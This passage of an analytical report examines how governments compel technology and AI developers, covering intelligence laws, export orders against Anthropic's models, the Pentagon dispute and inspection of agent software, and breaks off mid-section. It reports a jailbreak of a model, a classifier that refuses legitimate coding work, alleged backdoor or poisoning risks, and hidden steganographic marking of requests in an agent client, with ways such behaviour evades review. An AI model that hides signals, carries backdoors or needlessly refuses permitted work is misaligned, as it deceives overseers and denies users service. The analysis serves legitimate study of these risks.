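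The trade consultant Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argued that China has no independent judiciary to review the state's access to data and no requirement to disclose when access occurs. This puts the National Intelligence Law at the strongest grade of compulsion. Cory conceded that public evidence cannot settle whether the Chinese state deliberately uses its companies' foreign expansion to gather data, so the testimony is evidence of what China could demand but does not establish how often it does so.

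Lawyers disagree about whether these duties apply to Chinese companies' operations abroad. In a 2018 declaration to the US telecommunications regulator on behalf of Huawei, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make manufacturers plant spyware, and that the National Intelligence Law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries outside China. A subsidiary in Germany is a German company, and the Chinese law repeatedly limits intelligence work to what is lawful.

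Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that this analysis treated Chinese statutes as firm limits on the government, although companies have no dependable way to enforce those limits against the Communist Party or the security services. Supporters of a broad reading can also cite Article 10 of the National Intelligence Law, which provides for intelligence work both inside and outside China. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center argued in 2024 that critics overstate what the law requires. He also argued that its wording matters less than both sides assume, because the state could press a company for help without the law.

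Clarke and Daum are probably right that the statute is a poor guide to what would happen if a Chinese agency made a serious demand. The law's reach abroad also matters little for a product like Kimi Claw, which Moonshot controls from Beijing, but it becomes important when a Chinese-owned business has its own engineers, servers and update keys abroad. The managers there could then refuse an order that local law forbids them to obey, although the parent company might replace them or withhold the next version of the model.

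### American orders for data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country without an individual warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that the government can compel US companies to assist. In 2024, Congress extended this power to many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which may well include companies that host AI agents.

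The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how surveillance under Section 702 is approved. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets and send directives to the companies. A company can challenge a directive before the same court, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt. Yahoo challenged a directive under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008. The public did not learn of Yahoo's involvement until 2013, so a challenge may give customers no warning.

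Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but directives issued under it remain binding until they expire. The court had approved a new year of collection in March, and the Brennan Center for Justice calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Some senior members of both parties want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among its Democratic supporters. If Congress does not renew the law, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target whose data they want from an American company,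 and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails it kept in Ireland. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing a warrant for a foreigner's emails, just as for an American's. A European customer who asks Anthropic or OpenAI to keep data in Frankfurt therefore gains little protection against an American warrant if the company can still retrieve the data.

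### British and Australian orders to change a product

Britain and Australia have statutes written specifically to let the state order companies to make technical changes. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes these notices as secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. A notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied itself. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it.

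The notice only creates the means of access, and officials need separate authorisation before they use it on someone's data. Computer Weekly emphasised this limit in its analysis of the notice sent to Apple, which provided for targeted access rather than bulk surveillance. Even so, a company may have to weaken protection for millions of people so that officials can later obtain the data of a few. Britain can also give notices to companies abroad, so an American or Chinese developer with British customers isn't automatically exempt.

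Australia's 2018 assistance law separates requests from orders more clearly. An agency can issue a technical assistance request, which the company may refuse, or a technical assistance notice, which requires help the company can already give. A technical capability notice can require the company to build something new, but only if the Attorney-General and the communications minister both agree. When Parliament passed the law, a company that refused to comply with a notice could be fined about A$10 million. People who reveal a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

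These orders cannot make a company build a "systemic weakness", which the law defines as one affecting a whole class of technology, or stop it from fixing one. But the definition excludes weaknesses introduced selectively into the devices or services of a particular target. An order to add a backdoor to an AI model that everyone uses would probably be illegal, while an order to change the instructions that the model receives for a single suspect's account might be legal if agencies also have the warrant they need for the data. A company that objects to a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, and it can go to court.

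### Apple and the FBI in 2016

No general American statute provides for an order like the British notice, so the FBI turned to the All Writs Act of 1789 when it wanted Apple to change a product. The act lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI with a surveillance device. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden the company and whether the FBI needed its help.

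On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help investigators open an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone might make its data unreadable after ten wrong passcodes, so Apple was to write software that turned off this protection, removed the delays between attempts and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. The government pointed out that the software would run only on this phone and that Apple could keep it on its own premises. The government needed Apple's help because iPhones accept system software only if Apple has signed it, so the FBI was in effect asking to use Apple's update channel.

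Apple refused and published its reasons. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and argued that forcing them to write code violated the company's right to free speech. It worried more that many other investigators would demand the same tool once it existed. On February 29 a judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case, reasoning that Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. The California dispute ended without a ruling in March, when the FBI got into the phone with outside help and the government dropped its request.

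The case shows that a large American company can publicly refuse to weaken its product and avoid punishment. It doesn't show that US law forbids such orders, because a judge had granted this one and no higher court reviewed it. Apple's argument that the order was too burdensome might also be weaker for a hosted AI agent, because the developer may be able to add an instruction for one customer's account in minutes.

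### Apple and the British government since 2025

In January 2025 the British Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice covering encrypted iCloud backups worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so the company cannot read most of what they store in iCloud even if it receives a valid order. The notice was secret until the Washington Post revealed it in February. Apple then withdrew the option in Britain, saying it had never built a backdoor and never would. British users lost the protection even though Apple had kept that promise.

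Apple brought a claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary argued that revealing even the claim's existence and the parties' names would damage national security. The tribunal disagreed in its April 2025 judgment and allowed those details to be public.

American politicians also objected. President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about China, and the Director of National Intelligence ordered a legal review. The first notice reportedly covered Americans' data, and The Record noted that this appeared to contradict an agreement between the two countries not to intentionally target each other's citizens. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed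 Apple's case because circumstances had changed. Privacy International, a campaign group, continued its own challenge with Liberty, and by August 2026 Apple had filed a new challenge.

Officials still refused to confirm that any notice existed. In February 2026 the UK's information regulator decided that the Home Office was entitled to refuse confirmation in response to a freedom of information request (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tribunal overrode the policy on November 19 and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Its judges found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

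The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and plans a hearing in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep its existing ability to help catch criminals, and that officials never have direct access to a company's systems. The claim about existing ability is fair for most iCloud accounts, for which Apple still holds the keys, but less convincing for people who chose Advanced Data Protection precisely because Apple could not open their files.

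A leak first revealed the order, and Apple's resistance then helped bring it into the open. Most AI developers are smaller than Apple and would find it harder to afford years of litigation, or the loss of a national market if they chose to leave it.

### Does it matter that every state can compel its companies?

The United States, Britain and Australia also make companies hand over data, a fact that people who object to singling out Russian or Chinese suppliers can cite. Democracies also passed the two laws that most explicitly let a government order changes to products. The Internet Governance Project warned that other countries could use the argument made against Kaspersky against American software, and Kanuck warned that bans might provoke retaliation against US companies.

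The usual reply is that independent courts and public debate make abuse less likely. Cory contrasts Chinese companies with American ones, which publish reports on government demands and receive warrants and subpoenas that judges can review. The Apple disputes support this reply, since one US judge refused the US government's request and a British tribunal rejected the British government's claims of secrecy.

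A right to go to court protects a developer much less where judges rarely stop the security services, as Telegram found in Russia. In 2017 the FSB demanded information to decrypt users' messages. Telegram refused and went to court, but Russia's Supreme Court ruled against it in March 2018, and the authorities began blocking the service the next month. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that the Russian requirement violated the right to privacy, but by then Russia had left the court's system.

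However, courts that protect citizens well may do little for foreign customers. ODNI estimated that the United States had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, all of whom were supposed to be foreigners abroad. Congress is mainly debating the FBI's searches of the collected data for information about Americans, of which there were 7,413 that year. Campaigners want the FBI to get a warrant for those searches, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that their proposal would not protect users outside the United States.

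In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans no effective way to enforce their rights in court. The United States then created a review body for complaints from approved countries, and a lower EU court accepted the new arrangement in 2025. Customers in other countries cannot use that body. Americans also benefited when Britain narrowed its notice to Apple after their government objected, and few other governments could have put the same pressure on Britain.

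Independent courts therefore offer more protection against some harms than others. An American developer ordered to sabotage a foreign customer's servers would have good legal arguments and a strong commercial reason to fight the order, while a developer in China would have no independent court to turn to. But if US intelligence wanted a foreign customer's messages under Section 702, a court would already have approved the rules for collecting them, and the developer would probably comply without being allowed to tell the customer.

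## Government orders and pressure on AI developers

Governments pressured AI developers several times in 2026. In most cases, customers lost access to a product or risked losing it. None of the acts described here made a developer spy on its customers or sabotage their systems. This is limited reassurance, because customers notice immediately when a model stops working, but a surveillance order would probably be secret.

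| Act | Form and outcome | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|
| US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Formal order, lifted after 18 days | Withheld service |
| US request that OpenAI offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners | Request | Withheld service |
| US threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on use | Threat; the Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead | Changed terms, and possibly a changed product |
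| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | One court struck it down under one law, another upheld it under a second | Loss of a supplier for defence customers |
| China's export controls on AI technologies | Draft | Could withhold service or new versions |

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

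At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not specify the national security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

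The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

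The Bureau of Industry and Security did not need a judge's approval to send Anthropic its order by letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau issued it three days after the models' release. By contrast, it banned Kaspersky's software in 2024, nearly three years after the Justice Department asked for a review.

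### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak Fable, that is, get around its safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Its concern followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude and, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), owns at least a tenth of Anthropic. In the administration's account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call".

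Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had found several vulnerabilities this way and had once written code showing how to exploit one. But every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from foreign hackers, because they could use Kimi instead.

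Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute over it. The government could also reasonably have worried more about the next jailbreak than about this one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But that concern would apply to every powerful model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

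### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but users of a hosted model send prompts and get answers without seeing its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to technology was not by itself a release.

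Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, this reply is weak because the rules on release exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue that some individual answers are controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop a restricted item, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

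A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds. Anthropic had called the order unfair but complied the day it arrived. Customers could lose access to a hosted model even if the legal basis for an order is weak, because a developer can switch the model off in hours, while a court may need months to decide whether the government had the power to demand it.

### How the models came back

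On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

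Before the return, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When that happens, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 model handles the request.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

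- to give officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards;
- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

It is unclear which of these steps Commerce demanded. Lutnick's June 26 letter mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but, as Axios notes, does not elaborate. The classifier is the closest this case came to a compelled product change. After private talks between Anthropic and the government, programmers got back a tool that refused more of their legitimate work. Anthropic disclosed the change and this drawback, which a developer under a secret order could not do. The commitment to report misuse could also matter to customers, since such reports describe what users did, but Anthropic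 did not say it would hand over their prompts.

The government also used less formal pressure. According to Bove, Politico reported that the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order signed on June 2 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share new models with officials up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its best product overnight may not see the arrangement as entirely voluntary.

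### What customers lost

Fable's customers had no notice, whereas Kaspersky's American customers had more than three months. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned that companies might be using the models without realising it, because some integrations switch to the newest model automatically and others reach it through another supplier's product.

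Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every internal tool, coding environment and automated workflow that could call Fable or Mythos, then reroute or disable it. Companies could switch to Opus 4.8, but they might first have to check their promises to clients, data-handling rules or industry regulations. Axios reported that the suspension also weakened the cyber defences of US allies.

The damage would probably have been greater if the models had been in use for longer. Customers had spent only three days building on Fable, and most could return to whatever they had used the week before. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have stopped every agent that depended on them. Foreign customers also have more reason to worry than American ones. The order targeted them, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. If developers become able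 to verify nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer American customers would press for its withdrawal.

### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

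On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these events as undisputed facts. Its author, Judge Rita Lin, observed that the two threats were contradictory because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as indispensable.

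The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters most for compulsion. It shows that a government may try to override a limit that a developer has publicly promised to keep. The threat's immediate purpose was to get a product that the military could use more freely, and it was not directed at Anthropic's other customers. The restrictions existed only in the contract, so removing them would not by itself have changed the model. But if Claude had refused certain tasks because of its training, the Pentagon might next have demanded a retrained version.

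After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, allowing departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this ban on commercial dealings.

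Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone in 2016 and avoided punishment. Anthropic's refusal led more than 100 business customers to ask what the measures meant for them, and the company estimated it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Whether Anthropic could sabotage a deployed model

The Pentagon justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might use Claude against it. In a memo dated March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said the model might contain hidden biases and backdoors.

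Anthropic answered with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work. He said that Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no access to it afterwards, so Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. One safeguard in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot interfere with the model's answers. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they replace the old one.

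This evidence came from an employee of the company under suspicion, but the Pentagon knew how its own systems worked and had strong reason to contradict him. It did not, and it even relied on his description of the testing. Michael had sworn on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly" lacked backdoor access to the deployed model.

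Her conclusion applies to models deployed on the Pentagon's systems. Ordinary Claude Code customers use models on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, and the events of June showed how quickly Anthropic can turn such models off.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly "poison" a new version before delivering it. This is technically possible, and Ramasamy's evidence about deployed models does not rule it out. At a hearing on July 30, government lawyers said that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and OpenAI, whose models are also opaque, reached its own deal with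 the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

The case for singling out Anthropic therefore depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. A commander could reasonably dislike depending on a supplier that wants to be consulted in this way, but would need much more evidence to expect sabotage. Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

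The government's own behaviour also weakens its claim, because officials who expected sabotage would be unlikely to seek more of the company's software. The government had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using an early version of Mythos.

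### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company had to challenge their use in separate courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

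On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. She read this as covering covert acts and found that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

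The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers a supplier that may "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this required bad intent. The majority disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic's actions mattered, not its motives. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. That fear concerns what Anthropic might do before delivery, so the evidence about deployed models does not address it.

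Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's reading could make any contractor a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

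The majority's reading makes some sense from the customer's side, because a soldier whose software refuses a task at a critical moment is in the same danger whether or not the developer meant well. But under this reading, other customers learn much less from the label. A hospital or foreign ministry that learns the US government considers a developer a supply-chain risk might suspect hidden code, when the actual dispute was over terms the developer had published. Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

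The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed its own AI export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the draft takes effect, the state could stop a Chinese company from deploying a restricted model abroad, for example on a foreign customer's own servers.

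The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so it is narrower here than the American order, which cut off people who were only sending prompts to Anthropic's models. A foreign user of the hosted Kimi Claw could apparently keep using it. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the final list is pending, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

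The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. But if Moonshot's next open-weight model contained a listed technology, the company might need the state's permission to release it abroad.

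## What inspecting an agent's software can prove

A developer under a secret order cannot warn its customers, but a customer can sometimes find the order's effects by examining the software. Inspectors can read the source code, check that the installed program was built from it, reverse-engineer the program, or record what it sends over the network. These methods mostly apply to an agent's client, because customers cannot inspect programs on the developer's servers, and detecting hidden behaviour in a model's weights requires different tests.

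### Reading the source code

Source code is the text programmers write, which other software turns into a working program. A reviewer looks for the parts that open files, run commands or contact a server, and checks whether each one serves the product's purpose. If the reviewer finds nothing suspicious, this version probably doesn't contain a hidden function that is easy to spot, such as a secret password or an unexplained upload.

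A review gives much less protection against a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. In 2014, researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code failed to check the length of certain requests, which let attackers read private data from a server's memory. It had been public for about two years. The flaw was apparently an honest mistake, but a programmer acting under orders could write the same few lines, and a reviewer who found them could not tell whether they were deliberate.

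The findings of a clean review may not hold for the developer's next release. The developer may also be able to change the agent's behaviour without a new release, by setting a flag. A reviewer can find the code that a flag would switch on, but not the instructions that a server adds to the model's prompt, because those never appear in the client.

### Checking that the program matches the code

A developer could show reviewers clean code and ship something else, or an intruder could make the switch without the developer knowing. In 2020, hackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, replaced a source file while the company's computers were building its product. The stored source code stayed clean, but the official updates contained a backdoor, and about 18,000 customers received them. SolarWinds had signed those updates, but a digital signature only proves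 who released a program, not what it does.

Reproducible builds let other people check that a program was made from its published source code. The developer publishes the code with an exact list of the tools and settings used to turn it into the program. Others build the program on their own computers and compare the result with the official version, bit by bit. The comparison works only if the developer first removes harmless differences, such as build times or folder names.

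If the two files match, nothing was added between the published code and the program, unless the build tool adds the same backdoor for everyone, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed to be possible in 1984. A customer can also check whether its file is identical to everyone else's, which helps against an order aimed at that customer alone. But a match doesn't show that the code is harmless, and someone has to repeat the comparison for every update.

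### Taking the program apart

Analysts can also examine the installed program when the developer won't publish its code. They can convert the program back into readable code or run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Comparing two versions saves a lot of effort because it shows analysts what the developer changed.

Running a program rules out bad behaviour only under the conditions of the test. A hidden function can be set to run only on a certain date, in a certain country or with a certain server address. Reading the program's code can reveal such a function, but there is often a huge amount to read. *Inside Claude Code*, an article about a March 2026 leak of the client's source code, puts the leaked code at more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files.

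For small, critical pieces of software, engineers can write a mathematical proof and have a computer check every step. Such a proof covers all possible inputs, which no test can do, but only for the properties the engineers stated. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could decrypt Wi-Fi traffic by tricking a device into reinstalling an old key. Other researchers had already proved that the procedure for agreeing on keys was secure. Their proof was correct, because the attack worked without revealing the key. Similarly, a proof that an agent's client contacts only approved servers would not show what data the client sends them.

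### Recording network traffic

Recording a product's traffic shows which servers it contacts, how much it sends and, if the customer can decrypt the connection, what it sends. Companies can record an agent's requests by routing them through their own gateway, a server that passes them on to the model's host. A clean recording rules out unexpected transmissions only during the test, because the product could contain a function that the test didn't trigger, or a later update could add one.

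Agents are harder than most software to check by recording what they send. A hosted model legitimately receives long prompts full of code and logs, so a hidden signal can be sent inside a message the customer expects. The recording also cannot show whether the host keeps the data it receives or hands it to a government.

### Kaspersky's transparency programme

Kaspersky tried to answer its critics by letting outsiders inspect its software. It announced its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, a month after Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove its software. It opened a review centre in Zurich in 2018 and had about a dozen centres by 2024, including one in Massachusetts. At these centres, governments and business customers could read source code, updates and detection rules, and rebuild the software to compare it with the released version. Kaspersky also moved customers'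 threat data to Switzerland as part of the programme.

A Big Four accounting firm audited how Kaspersky created and released its detection rules, and completed its first report in 2019. The auditors examined whether the company protected the rules against unauthorised changes. Such protection helps against a hacker or a rogue employee. But if Kaspersky's managers ordered a change because the FSB demanded it, the change would be authorised and could pass every control.

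In July 2024, after the US had banned sales of its software, Kaspersky publicised a more ambitious offer to process American users' data in the United States and let an independent third party check the data it received and the updates and detection rules it sent out. The company complained that the Commerce Department had not taken up the proposal.

There is a good case that this outside review should have been enough. If a reviewer outside Russia's reach could block any update, malware that Moscow ordered Kaspersky to install would have to get past that reviewer. Checks on incoming data could expose a search for documents marked "top secret". Commerce had objected that Kaspersky's leaders could change its privacy policies whenever they liked, but they had no such control over an outside reviewer's judgement. Few of Kaspersky's competitors offered anything comparable.

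The Bureau of Industry and Security objected that Kaspersky's engineers could design vulnerabilities into the source code, and that most of the design work took place outside the United States. Outside review does not solve this problem, which Heartbleed also illustrates. The bureau also found that the measures did not address deliberately withheld signatures. A reviewer can examine the signatures Kaspersky sends, but has no obvious way to notice one it withheld from a chosen customer.

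Kaspersky could change its data-collection indicators daily, so a reviewer would also have had to keep up with that pace or delay protection against new malware.

These objections, like the case for the ban itself, are weaker for households than for a power company or a defence contractor, which Russian intelligence might attack with a single well-disguised flaw. Ordinary users had most reason to fear mass data collection or crude sabotage, which an independent reviewer would have made much harder to hide.

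### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain inspected the products of Huawei, a Chinese network-equipment maker, continuously for about a decade. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British cyber security official oversaw the work and published annual reports.

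In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. One reason was that the centre, after eight years of work, still could not confirm that the source code it had reviewed was the code running in British networks. Without that confirmation, a clean review has little value.

The 2019 report described serious defects in Huawei's engineering. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL in four versions and 304 partial copies from 14 versions. An engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board again gave only limited assurance in 2020.

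The centre gave Britain detailed knowledge of Huawei's software that it could not have got from knowing where the company was based. Most of that knowledge was about how well the software was made rather than whether Huawei was acting for the Chinese state. A deliberate flaw in badly organised code would be hard to tell apart from the many accidental ones, so finding no backdoor in such code is weak evidence that none exists.

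In July 2020 the British government told network operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to have it all removed by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a US sanction that cut Huawei off from its usual chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and officials doubted that they could still manage the risk, because their years of examining the old designs gave them limited assurance about the new ones.

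Kaspersky's centres offered less than this. Customers and officials could visit them to examine code, whereas Britain had a permanent staff studying Huawei's products. Antivirus rules also change far more often than base station software.

### How Claude Code marked some prompts

The date marker that Anthropic hid in Claude Code is a test case for inspecting a real AI agent. A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 first noticed that the client disabled its remote-control feature when a proxy was in use. The user took the program apart and unexpectedly found hidden code, according to KOCPC's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism*. Thereallo (2026) published the relevant functions in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, examined several versions and reproduced the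 results.

Claude Code tells the model today's date as part of the background information in its prompts. The hidden code could alter that sentence in four steps:

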